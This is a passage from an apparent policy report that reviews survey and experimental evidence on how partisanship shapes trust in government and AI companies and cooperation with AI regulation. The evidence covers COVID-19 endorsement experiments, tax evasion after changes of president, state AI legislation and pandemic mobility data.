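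Party still made some difference. If Republicans were about two-fifths of the sample, about 25% of the other respondents trusted the government more and 17% trusted Anthropic more. The government's lead was therefore 8 points among non-Republicans, compared with 29 points among Republicans. But if Democrats had followed the pattern from March, Anthropic would have been far ahead among them.

One possible explanation is that the two sides had switched roles. In March, Anthropic was defending limits on AI that the government wanted to remove, but by June it was objecting to limits the government was imposing. A Democrat who generally prefers caution could have backed the more restrictive side both times. The June question also referred to "the U.S. government" without naming a politician, and it asked who should judge a product that Anthropic was selling. Someone could trust the government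 more than Anthropic to make that judgment and still suspect that the order was political.

### Suspicion of motives

Verasight asked respondents directly about AI companies' motives for proposing regulations, but not about anyone else's motives. 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 15% thought the companies had both motives equally. The other 33% did not have enough information to judge.

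None of these polls asked a matching question about the government, such as whether officials restricted Anthropic's models because of danger, politics, or both. A poll could ask half its sample this question about a Republican administration and the other half about a Democratic one. The answers would still not show whether anyone disobeys orders about AI models, since hardly any respondents will ever have to implement one.

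People who distrust both companies and politicians may want somebody else to make decisions about AI. In the ITIF survey, more respondents said they trusted an independent scientific or ethics review board most on AI decisions than any other group, but only 22% chose it. The military and AI companies were each chosen by 14%, and 25% were not sure.

### Trust after a change of president

In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Both times, the party that did not hold the presidency was more sceptical, as would be expected if people distrust regulation by a government the other party runs.

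People may have changed their minds because their party won or lost the presidency, or because government policy changed as well. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan opposed regulation, so a Democrat who wanted strict rules had reason to lose confidence even without suspecting officials of favouritism. This could help explain why scepticism rose by 20 points among Democrats but fell by only 9 among Republicans. One change of president is not enough to separate the two explanations. A future Democratic president who also opposed regulation would provide a better test.

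In March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 36% trusted the United States, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Republicans showed nearly the reverse pattern, with 54% trusting the United States and 33% the European Union.

National averages can hide this kind of movement. In January 2026, Fox News found that 36% of registered voters were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, little changed since 2023, but the figure was 57% among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. In a poll reported in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, and Republicans were divided. Having their party in the White House has therefore reassured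 only some Republicans.

Concern about AI has shifted similarly. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life fell 9 points to 50%, while the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 51%. The overall share hardly changed and was 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. In an October AP-NORC poll covered in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast.

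The parties are also moving apart in their views of AI companies. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the figures were 53% and 65%. Over the same two years, OpenAI's reputational advantage among Republicans grew from 1 point to 12 in the Axios Harris poll. A restriction on OpenAI could therefore seem more partisan now than it would have in 2024, whoever imposed it.

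Support for safety measures has been steadier. In June 2024, when Biden was still president, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans told the AI Policy Institute that they preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible. The questions in 2026 were different, but the two parties' answers were still close.

Democrats and Republicans differ much more when judging the government's record. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults, drawn from a panel recruited by random sampling. In June and July 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In February and March, the figures were 77% and 53%. The gap of more than 20 points may partly reflect Republicans' reluctance to criticise their own administration, though most did criticise it.

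### Agreement and division among legislators

The partisan gap can also narrow among officials who make laws. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which narrowed the gap from 32 points to 16. The parties had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits but disagreed more about what the government should do.

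Jacobson and colleagues surveyed legislators from 44 states. About two-thirds wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation to softer kinds of oversight. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. Legislators who agree on a safety rule may therefore still refuse to fund the staff needed to enforce it.

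The researchers also studied four sets of debates over state laws, which show how their four triggers of polarization work. In Idaho in 2019, the outcome depended on how the problem was defined. A bill on software that assesses defendants before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias, but some Republicans denied that racial bias existed. The bill's Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and focused on letting the public inspect how the software worked. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

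In Illinois, the choice of policy tool mattered more. Both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

Two Colorado bills illustrate how party support can depend on who takes part in the debate and which policy area a bill belongs to. Civil rights and consumer groups supported a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing, while insurance associations opposed it and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill on facial recognition won more Republican support, although it was stricter. Six academics backed it, and because it covered schools as well as police, legislators did not treat it purely as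 a dispute about crime.

The parties sometimes agreed on a law while wanting different things. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that some Republicans accepted light rules to prevent stricter ones, while some Democrats saw them as a first step towards stricter ones. They call this a "pseudo-consensus". Business interests could also produce agreement. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the assessment software threatened, helped to draft the Idaho bill. The study covers only laws that passed, so it cannot show how often partisan conflict stopped a bill.

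All four debates took place before most voters had heard of ChatGPT. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that by September 2026, Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue of AI and nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate it. If voters come to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause, Republicans may reject a measure they would support in a poll that mentioned no party.

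## Experiments that change who backs a measure

To test whether a party's name changes opinions of a safety measure, researchers show everyone the same measure and choose at random which sponsor to name. Suppose 1,000 people read the same plan to license AI models, but half read that Democrats proposed it and half that Republicans did. Random assignment makes the two groups similar in everything else, including their politics. If Republicans in the first group support the plan less than Republicans in the second, the named sponsor is almost certainly the reason.

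An ordinary poll cannot isolate the effect of who backs a measure, because real Democratic and Republican plans also differ in content. Researchers had an unusual opportunity to test this effect during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many governments were considering similar restrictions at the same time. In their experiments, the effect of naming a sponsor ranged from large to none.

### Politicians, coalitions and experts

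*Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole et al., 2022) reports an experiment run in seven countries in August 2020. The researchers asked 12,955 people to rate a plan for managing the pandemic from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). They attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts, including the World Health Organization. The average rating was 0.66 when they attributed it to politicians from the opposing side, 0.93 for a coalition, 0.99 for experts and 1.00 for politicians from the respondent's own side.

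The gap between opposing and friendly politicians was therefore only about a third of a point. Changing the plan itself made more than twice as much difference. Respondents who read about an 18-month lockdown that aimed to keep case numbers down gave it an average rating of 1.26. Those who read about a 6-month lockdown with fewer restrictions and more emphasis on economic recovery gave it an average of 0.49.

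Respondents also rated how much they liked and trusted the politicians, again from −3 to +3. They gave their own side 0.65 and the opposing side −1.76, a gap of 2.4 points. Most people's distrust of the sponsor evidently did not carry over fully to the plan. The small gap in support may also be overstated, because respondents rated the politicians before reading the plan, which could have reminded them of old hostilities.

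A coalition seems a good choice of backer for a government that wants broad support. Respondents' support was 0.27 points higher when a coalition backed a measure than when opposing politicians did, and hardly lower than when politicians from their own side did.

Sponsors mattered most in Sweden and Italy in this experiment and had no detectable polarizing effect in the United Kingdom. The United States was not unusually divided. But Cole, Flores and colleagues had found, in April 2020 experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom, that people preferred policies from their own leaders to the same policies from opponents. The later British result may therefore reflect the timing or the particular plan rather than anything lasting about British politics.

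A second American experiment by Flores and colleagues found much larger effects. Between 30 October and 15 November 2020, they asked 2,463 people about policies for sharing vaccines with other countries. Democrats rated a policy 1.28 points higher when it came from Joe Biden and Democratic policymakers than when it came from Donald Trump and Republican policymakers. Republicans rated it 1.41 points higher when it came from Trump's side. These gaps were about four times as large as the average gap in the first experiment, and twice as large as the difference in ratings between the two policies. The survey took place around the presidential election between Biden and Trump, when party loyalty was probably near its strongest.

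### Trump, Fauci and the CDC

*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of American experiments, ten run between 2020 and 2022 with 85,191 respondents. Some tested endorsements by politicians, celebrities and Anthony Fauci, then a senior government scientist. Others tested guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, or plain information about COVID-19 and the vaccines.

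In an October 2020 experiment, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, people read about a safe and free vaccine and said how likely they were to get it. About two-thirds of those who read no endorsement said they were likely to. The share was 9 points lower among those who read that Trump endorsed the vaccine. His endorsement reduced intentions among Democrats and raised them among strong Republicans. Fauci's endorsement raised intentions by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When both men endorsed it, the effects roughly cancelled out.

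| Named backer | Date | Respondents | Outcome | Average effect | Difference between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | October 2020 | All adults | Likely to get vaccine | −9.2 points | Large |
| Fauci | October 2020 | All adults | Likely to get vaccine | +5.5 points | Not detected |
| Biden | April 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | Likely to get vaccine | −9.7 points | Not clear |
| Obama | April 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | Likely to get vaccine | −10.9 points | Not clear |
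| CDC | June 2021 | All adults | Support for mask advice | +6.0 points | Not detected |
| CDC | September 2021 | All adults | Support for mask advice | +1.5 points | Not detected |

In April 2021, by contrast, endorsements by Biden and former president Barack Obama reduced intentions to get vaccinated among Democrats as well as Republicans, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that Democrats who were still unvaccinated may have had weak ties to their party, or that any endorsement made people suspect something was wrong with the vaccine. Fauci's endorsement no longer helped, and its estimated effect was negative but not statistically significant.

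The drop in Fauci's measured influence between October and April may reflect a change in who was asked rather than a loss of influence. In October nobody had been able to get a vaccine, so the experiment could include everyone. By April many of the most willing people had already been vaccinated, and the experiment included only those who had not.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 unvaccinated people trust Fauci and 40 do not. His endorsement raises the share who intend to get the vaccine by 12 points among those who trust him and lowers it by 4 points among those who don't, so the average effect is +5.6 points. Then 50 of the people who trust him get vaccinated. Only 10 of the 50 people still unvaccinated trust him, so the average effect of the same endorsement among them is −0.8 points, even though nobody has changed their mind about Fauci.

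People's opinions of Fauci may also have changed, because Trump began to criticise him strongly after losing the election. Baxter-King and colleagues repeated their analysis for people who, according to a statistical model, would probably still be unvaccinated in late 2022. The patterns were similar, but the groups were small and the estimates imprecise, so the reason for Fauci's apparent decline remains uncertain. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* (Reddinger, Levine and Charness, 2022) reports another experiment from April 2021, in which Fauci's endorsement reduced conservatives' stated intention to get vaccinated. The researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, and they too studied only unvaccinated people.

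The CDC experiments are more encouraging for regulators. In June 2021 the agency advised only unvaccinated people to wear masks indoors in public. Telling respondents that this was the CDC's recommendation raised support for it from 24% to 30%. By September the agency was advising everyone to wear masks, and mentioning its recommendation raised support from 68% to 69.5%. Both times, support changed by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, even though the CDC was part of a Democratic administration. People therefore do not always treat a federal agency's name as a cue about the president's party.

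The September result is closer to the case of a safety regulator, because the CDC was advising a stricter rule. The effect was also much smaller, at 1.5 points. Support was already high, so it had less room to rise, but an effect that small is a weak basis for a strategy.

Baxter-King and colleagues also tested vaccine mandates. They asked unvaccinated people to imagine a restaurant meal, a concert, a sports game or a trip, and varied whether it required proof of vaccination. The requirement slightly increased willingness to get vaccinated for every activity except concerts, and its effect did not differ consistently between the parties. But for two of the four activities, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a 10-point difference between the parties. They did not attribute the requirement to any politician, so the experiment tested the effect of a rule rather than of a sponsor.

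The researchers conclude that guidance and information are safer than political endorsements. Their conclusion is plausible, but they did not compare Trump and the CDC on the same question. The endorsement experiments asked about getting a vaccine, while the CDC experiments asked for opinions about masks. The researchers also did not register their analyses in advance, because health officials needed answers quickly. Guidance and information often had no effect on anyone, and only two of the five information experiments produced a clear increase in intentions.

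*Partisanship, Messaging, And The COVID-19 Vaccine* (Golos, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) found that scientific messages raised the odds of intending to get vaccinated by 32% in May compared with partisan messages. (If half the people who saw a partisan message intended to get the vaccine, about 57% of those who saw a scientific one would.) In October, scientific messages more than doubled the odds among Democrats but had no significant effect on independents or Republicans.

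### Why many experiments find no effect

Other researchers changed who backed a measure and found no effect. For *Partisan endorsement experiments do not affect mass opinion on COVID-19*, Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021) surveyed 3,000 Americans from 21 to 23 March 2020. Respondents read a CDC warning about the virus. Some also read that Democrats in Congress supported the warning, some that Republicans did, and some that both parties did. A separate part of the experiment added a quotation from Trump in which he played down the danger.

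The messages had no consistent effect on trust in institutions or on support for 20 policies. Trump's words did reduce concern about the virus among Republicans, so the treatment was strong enough to notice. But the sample was too small to detect most effects that depended on a combination of messages. Opinion also had little room to move on some policies. A survey that Baxter-King and colleagues cite found that 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of cancelling large gatherings that month.

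Expert sources did not always change people's views either. *The Effects of Source Cues and Issue Frames During COVID-19* (Case, Eddy and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 4,686 Americans read arguments about topics such as isolating at home and voting by mail. The argument about isolation came from either a physician or a recovering patient, and the one about voting from either an election official or a voter. The source made no difference to people's views, although the experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected even a small effect. The Loop's *Covid-19 has been a double-edged sword for experts* describes an experiment in Germany and the United Kingdom in which endorsements by public bodies did not raise support for lockdowns on average, and may have lowered it slightly.

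Pepinsky (2022), in *Elite Endorsement Experiments about COVID-19*, collected several null results, including his own, and argued that they cannot show that endorsements do not matter. He considered whether endorsements have no effect or matter in ways that a survey experiment cannot reproduce. He still believed the latter, and admitted that his own findings had barely changed his view. He concluded that the experiments were too weak to test any theory.

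His criticism should also make people cautious about positive results, because if finding no effect would not count against a theory, finding one does not support it much. But he goes too far in calling the null results uninformative. A large experiment that finds no effect is good evidence that mentioning a sponsor once, in a short text, changes little. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of party leaders repeating the same message for months, which is how most people learn their party's position.

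One experiment Pepinsky lists comes closer to testing perceived partisanship. Myers gave 2,455 people news coverage that described the pandemic in nonpartisan terms, as a conflict between the parties, or as a game that one party was winning. The description had no effect on a wide range of opinions and actions, except that people who read about a game wanted slightly less pandemic news. Telling people that the parties are fighting over a measure may therefore do little harm by itself. That is different from telling them that officials imposed the measure to hurt their opponents.

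Another reason for null results is that some people assume a sponsor even when nobody names one. For *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs*, Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2020) measured people's hostility to the other party in July 2019, before the pandemic. In April 2020 they asked some of the same people to assess President Trump's response to the virus and others to assess the United States' response.

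Among the least hostile Democrats, the country's response scored 2.42 on a four-point scale and Trump's scored 1.96. The most hostile Democrats rated the two almost the same, at 1.16 and 1.05. Among Republicans, the least hostile rated Trump's response well above the country's, while the most hostile gave both about 3.1. Hostility was not randomly assigned, so some other difference between these people could explain part of the result. Still, the result suggests that leaving the president's name off an order will not reassure the voters who are most suspicious of him. They may regard an order from the Commerce Department as the president's anyway.

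### A field trial with real vaccinations

Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, counted vaccinations, whereas almost all of the other experiments recorded only what people said. In surveys, 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in Trump's advice about the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor's and 11% for Fauci's. The researchers therefore made a 27-second video from news clips of Trump recommending the vaccine. In October 2021 they spent just under $100,000 showing it as a YouTube advertisement in 1,014 randomly chosen counties where vaccination had lagged, and compared them with similar counties that did not get it.

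The campaign added an estimated 103 vaccinations in the average treated county, or about 104,000 in total, which would be roughly one for each dollar spent. But the estimate is very uncertain. If the campaign had no effect, chance would produce an increase at least this large about 10% of the time (one-tailed p = 0.097), and researchers usually require less than 5%.

A one-tailed test also detects only effects in the expected direction. Larsen and colleagues chose it because most unvaccinated people were Republicans, whom they expected Trump to persuade. Yet the drop in intentions after Biden's and Obama's endorsements suggests that a well-meant message can backfire among unvaccinated people. A two-tailed test, which allows for harm, would give a p-value of about 0.19 and a 95% confidence interval from about 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more. The trial is therefore weak evidence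 that Trump's message increased vaccinations, though it is better evidence that the message did not seriously backfire.

The result also depends on how the researchers measured vaccination. When they used the percentage of residents vaccinated and gave larger counties more weight, the increase was not significant even at the 10% level. They had planned in advance to use the number of vaccinations instead, so they did not choose that measure because it gave a stronger result.

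Even a precise result would not show that Trump was the reason, because the researchers did not test a non-political advertisement, which they acknowledge might have worked equally well. The campaign also seems to have been more effective where Trump was less popular. The estimated effect was 259 vaccinations higher in counties where he had won less than 69.4% of the vote in 2016 than in the others, though this difference is uncertain too. If people simply followed their leader, the effect would more likely be larger where he was more popular. Opposition to the vaccine may have been so strong in the most conservative counties that even Trump could not overcome it. Crowds of his supporters booed him that autumn when he recommended vaccination.

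### Experiments on AI rules

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment that varied who would be in charge of an AI rule, but not which party proposed it. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries saw pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal emphasised either safety or innovation, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

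People chose proposals that emphasised safety about 12 percentage points more often than those that emphasised innovation. Whether governments or firms were in charge made a difference of only about 3 points. Americans preferred government authority, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Respondents on the left and right had similar preferences. As in the pandemic experiment across seven countries, the content of a proposal mattered more than who backed it.

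But a real order comes from a particular administration, not from "the government" in the abstract. Naming Bernie Sanders reduced Republican support for the stock plan in Verasight's poll, but that plan would redistribute wealth, which Sanders is well known for supporting. A politician's name might have less effect on support for a technical safety test.

### Separating the sponsor from the motive

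People can support a proposal less because the other party sponsors it, without suspecting that party's motives. Baxter-King and colleagues describe two leading explanations for the effect of party cues. People may adjust their opinions to fit their party identity, or they may use the sponsor to infer what a policy is like. A Republican who hears that Democrats wrote an AI bill may reasonably expect it to contain more regulation than she wants, even if she thinks the Democrats sincerely believe in it.

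An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by varying the motive as well as the sponsor. Participants might read that a Democratic or Republican governor had restricted a chatbot. Some would also read that the safety office had applied the same published test to every company, and others that the governor's aide had asked the office to punish a critic. Support might fall by 10 points when the governor belonged to the other party, which would be the effect of the sponsor, and by 25 points when the aide had asked for punishment, which would be the effect of the motive. The experiment could also show whether people forgive a partisan motive in their own party.

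Some existing experiments come close to this. *When do we care about political neutrality?* reports one that tested whether people react differently to bias that helps their own side and bias that harms it. In it, 344 Israelis read an article that was plainly for or against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The paper calls the public's reaction to political bias hypocritical. This is in some tension with the park rangers experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which Trump supporters backed an association less when it endorsed him. People may dislike politics in an organisation they expect to be neutral but tolerate it in news coverage.

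Agreement between opponents can make a partisan motive seem less likely. In *Disagreeing on Whether Agreement Is Persuasive*, participants read that either nine or six of ten legislators had voted for an optional provision of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. When participants knew the legislators were half Democrats and half Republicans, their attitudes were more favourable after a nine-to-one vote than after a six-to-four vote (5.12 against 4.41). Without that information, the size of the majority made no significant difference. Participants may have thought a policy backed by both parties was unlikely to be a partisan trick, or just that it was likely to be good.

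In an experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang told some of more than 4,000 Americans that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Biden in the 2020 presidential election. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less, were less likely to request its articles about vaccines, and trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust hardly increased. The endorsement didn't change the journal's vaccine research, so these changes came from what people thought of the source. This is closer to a motive effect than the sponsor experiments are, although a journal that openly supports a candidate gives people more reason for suspicion than most regulators do.

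### Separating intentions from conduct

Survey respondents don't have to act on their answers. Someone can express dislike of Trump by rejecting a vaccine he endorses, and still get the vaccine when it becomes available. Answers like this would make sponsors seem more important than they are. Someone else can promise to get the vaccine and never make an appointment, which could hide how little an endorsement achieved.

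An Italian experiment shows that a measure's sponsor can affect people's opinions and conduct differently. In May 2020, Farjam, Bianchi and colleagues showed 1,131 adults in Lombardy a set of proposed restrictions, attributed to scientific experts, to politicians, to both, or to nobody (*Dangerous liaisons*, 2021). Participants then said how much they supported tougher enforcement, including higher fines and compulsory contact tracing. They could also give up a lottery ticket worth €1 to have the researchers donate its value to a COVID-19 charity.

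| Named source | Approximate share who donated | Support for tougher enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | Baseline |
| Scientific experts | 82% | About the same |
| Politicians | 75% | Lower |
| Experts and politicians together | 64% | About the same |

The donation figures are calculated from the researchers' statistical model. Politicians alone reduced support for enforcement but did not affect donations. When politicians appeared alongside experts, support was close to the baseline but donations fell. Researchers who measured only support would have concluded that a joint recommendation was harmless. The sample came from Facebook and three-quarters of it were women, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Donating €1 to charity also differs from obeying a restriction.

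Neither this experiment nor the vaccination trial tested what people do under threat of punishment. The trial is therefore more informative about whether an AI developer would help voluntarily, such as by reporting a flaw when no rule requires it, than about whether it would obey an order. Even that comparison is loose, because a company's lawyers and engineers would probably discuss such a report for days, whereas most people who saw Trump's video stopped watching within ten seconds.

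## Behaviour on record: tax returns and COVID-19 rules

Americans report about 99% of the wages that their employers also report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), but only 37% of the income that is hardest to check, as noted earlier. Cullen and colleagues used this difference to study whether people evade more tax when the other party holds the presidency. Their study is the closest thing to a natural experiment on politics and evasion, because an election can suddenly put millions of people on the losing side while the same federal tax rules apply to everyone.

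### Tax evasion after a change of president

Republican George W. Bush won the presidency from the Democrats in 2000, and Barack Obama won it back for them in 2008. Each election brought one party's counties into alignment with the president and took the other party's counties out of it. Cullen and colleagues studied 1,907 counties that voted for the same party in every presidential election from 1996 to 2008. They compared tax returns for 1999 with those for 2001, and 2007 with 2009. They left out 2000 and 2008 because people earned income in those years under one president and reported it under the next.

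The researchers measured a county's alignment as the average share of its two-party vote that went to the president's party. A county that usually gives Democrats 65% of the vote has an alignment of 65% under Obama and 35% under Bush. This change of 30 percentage points was about the average in the study.

The main difficulty was separating evasion from real changes in income, since a county's businesses may report less because they earned less. The researchers used the forms that employers, banks and others send to the IRS to estimate each county's income. They then tested whether residents reported less than those forms and local unemployment would predict.

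Reported wages serve as a check. Workers can hardly hide their wages, so the amounts they report should not change with political feelings. If reported wages had fallen along with business income, the cause would probably have been something other than evasion. But this check cannot rule out every economic explanation. The controls include the wages on employers' forms, so reported wages would match those forms even in a recession that hurt only small businesses.

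The study therefore also used other signs of evasion. One involves the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which gives money to people with low earnings. Some self-employed people report almost exactly the lowest income that qualifies for the largest payment, and audits have linked this pattern to false reporting. Another sign is the number of audits, because computers choose most audited returns by looking for unusual figures.

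| Measure | Change when a typical county moves into alignment |
|---|---|
| Reported wages | None detected |
| Reported financial and retirement income | None detected |
| Reported business and rental income | +2.6% |
| Self-employed people claiming the EITC | −1.2% |
| Suspiciously exact EITC claims | −2.3% |
| Audits | Almost −4% |

Losing the presidency therefore reduced reported business and rental income by about 2.6%, or $50 per resident. If people had been reporting $37 of every $100 they earned, they would now report about $36, so most evasion seems unrelated to who is president.

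The effect on people whose party lost may be larger than the effect on the county as a whole, because even a strongly Democratic county has many Republicans whose alignment moves the other way. The researchers' model implies a change of roughly 8.6% in a county where everyone votes for the same party (0.086 × 0.3 ≈ 0.026). That is more than half the 15% increase that another study found in the year after an audit. However, this comparison assumes that the people who changed their reporting were those whose party had won or lost, which cannot be checked with county totals.

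The study compares counties moving in opposite directions, so it cannot show whether the losing side hid more income, the winning side hid less, or both. The researchers' agreement with the IRS also did not allow separate estimates for Democratic and Republican counties.

The results were less consistent when Cullen and colleagues looked at each election separately. The changes in reported income and audits came from 2008, while the clearest changes in EITC claims came from 2000. In 2008, suspiciously exact EITC claims moved in the opposite direction from the one expected in two of the three versions of the analysis. Some trends had also begun before that election, which took place during a financial crisis. The results held up when the researchers added many controls, including house prices, but the study covers only two changes of president, and its main income result depends on correctly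 accounting for one unusual recession.

#### Costs, fear and attitudes

The compliance rule predicts that a loss of legitimacy should matter less where evasion is already difficult. Some states base their own income tax on the figures in the federal return, which makes it harder to cheat on one tax without cheating on the other. In those states, alignment had less effect on EITC claims and audits, as expected. But its effect on reported income was no weaker, contrary to the paper's conclusion that all three responses were weaker. Most of the effects were larger in counties out of alignment with both the president and the governor.

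Fear of audits probably does not explain the results. If people expected a friendly administration to audit them less, they would have evaded more when their party was in power, but they evaded less. Cullen and colleagues also found three surveys that asked about both party and audits, and Democrats' and Republicans' expectations did not differ significantly in any of them.

Attitudes towards government are a more likely explanation. In a long-running national survey, people who shared the president's party had more confidence in the executive branch. They were also less likely to think that their taxes were too high or that the government spent too much.

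These attitudes differ from a belief that a policy has a partisan motive. A Democrat who hid income in 2007 may have objected to how the Bush administration spent money without believing that it had designed the tax to hurt Democrats. The study is good evidence that who holds power can affect hidden non-compliance, but it does not measure how much of the effect comes from suspicion of partisan motives.

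Governments have found it hard to improve compliance by explaining what taxes pay for. Cullen and colleagues review experiments in which tax authorities sent people letters about the benefits of public spending. The letters had no effect on tax collected in Uruguay, Argentina, Minnesota or Belgium, or on a German church tax. They worked in Norway, where they included a moral appeal, and in the United Kingdom, where they persuaded people to pay overdue tax they had already declared.

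### Company taxes and the British poll tax

Evidence about companies would be more relevant to AI developers, but it is contradictory. Cullen and colleagues cite two studies of chief executives' political donations. Christensen and colleagues (2015) found that companies avoided less tax if their chief executives gave more to Republicans, while Francis and colleagues (2016) found the opposite.

Neither finding shows whether companies cheat when they distrust the government, because tax avoidance can be lawful and both studies classified executives by party rather than by whether their party held the presidency. A better test would follow the same companies through several changes of president and compare income they could hide with income they could not.

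Evasion may continue after its cause has gone. In 1990, the British government introduced the poll tax, an unpopular flat-rate charge on adults, to fund local government in England and Wales. Besley, Jensen and Persson (2019) found that tax payments fell immediately and remained lower long after the government abolished the poll tax. They attribute this to a change in social norms. Once many people had stopped paying, not paying may have started to seem normal.

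A regulator that withdraws a distrusted measure may therefore not regain the cooperation it had before. The poll tax shows that an unpopular measure can have lasting effects, but people had many reasons to dislike it, including that rich and poor paid the same amount. The case therefore can't show that suspicion of a partisan motive caused those effects. Norms may also spread differently among a few AI developers than among millions of households.

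### Staying at home in 2020

People who ignored advice to stay at home during the COVID-19 pandemic usually did so openly, and much of the advice had no legal force. Their movements are therefore better evidence about voluntary cooperation than about evasion.

Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and public health*, used location data from about 45 million mobile devices to count visits to shops, restaurants and other public places between January and July 2020. They compared counties at the 90th percentile of Donald Trump's 2016 vote share (about 81%) with counties at the 10th (about 41%). With other differences held constant, the more Republican counties had 11.5% more visits in the week of 6 April, when Americans moved around least, and 15.2% more in the week of 11 May, when the gap was widest.

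These percentages can make the gap seem larger than it was. By the week of 6 April, visits across the country had fallen by 64%, with large drops in both Republican and Democratic counties. If a typical county had 100 visits a week in January, it had 36 in April, and the party gap was about four visits.

Other studies found differences in the same direction. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, a survey from early in the pandemic, found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say they had adopted several protective behaviours. Gollwitzer and colleagues found that movement fell less in Republican counties than in Democratic ones between March and May 2020, and that the gap grew. Johns Hopkins' review of that study, *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*, recommends caution because partisanship and distancing are both hard to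 measure.

#### Governors' recommendations

If suspicion of the other party had reduced cooperation, people should have responded less to governors from that party. Grossman, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Political partisanship influences behavioral responses to governors' recommendations for COVID-19 prevention* (2020), using phone data from 3,100 counties in March 2020. They used Twitter posts to find when each governor first urged people to stay at home, then compared how residents' behaviour changed in states where governors did so earlier and later.

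A governor's recommendation increased the time a typical phone spent at home by 10.4 minutes a day. The legal orders that followed had a similar effect. In Democratic-leaning counties, the recommendation had almost five times as much effect as the order, perhaps because many residents were already at home when the order came. In Republican-leaning counties, the two effects were nearly the same.

Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning counties responded equally to recommendations from Democratic governors. This is evidence against the simple account that Republicans ignored Democratic officials out of distrust. The counties differed mainly under Republican governors, whose recommendations had more effect in Democratic-leaning counties. Those counties also responded more to Republican governors than to Democratic ones.

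Grossman and colleagues suggest that people found a warning more convincing when it went against the governor's party. In March 2020, Trump and much of the conservative media were sceptical of the danger, so a Republican governor had little obvious political reason to ask people to stay at home. The same logic applies in the earlier Bayesian example, where a restriction is more informative when it comes from a regulator who would rather not impose it.

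However, the Republican governors who acted early may have been unusual. By 21 March, 16 Democratic governors but only four Republicans had used social media to tell people to stay at home. The early Republicans governed states such as Massachusetts and Maryland, where a Republican needs many Democratic votes to win. Democrats there may simply have liked their governor. The study also covers only the first month of the crisis, before many people had formed firm views about the restrictions.

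### Vaccination and deaths

Party differences were larger in vaccination than in movement. *Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics* uses a survey covering about the first 13 months of the American pandemic.

| Behaviour | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily contacts | 6.6 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Wore a mask, among people with contacts | 54.8% | 53.8% | 65.6% |
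| Vaccinated by May 2021 | 57.1% | 60.7% | 74.0% |

Independents were much closer to Republicans than to Democrats on masks and vaccination, so a theory that explains only why Republicans resisted is incomplete. Democrats may have been unusually cautious, or people without a party may have had their own reasons for doubt.

Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, examined whether Republicans were also more likely to die. They linked 538,159 deaths in Ohio and Florida between 2018 and 2021 to voter records from 2017. They used the deaths in 2018 and 2019 to predict how many people would have died without the pandemic. An excess death rate of 20% means 20% more deaths than predicted.

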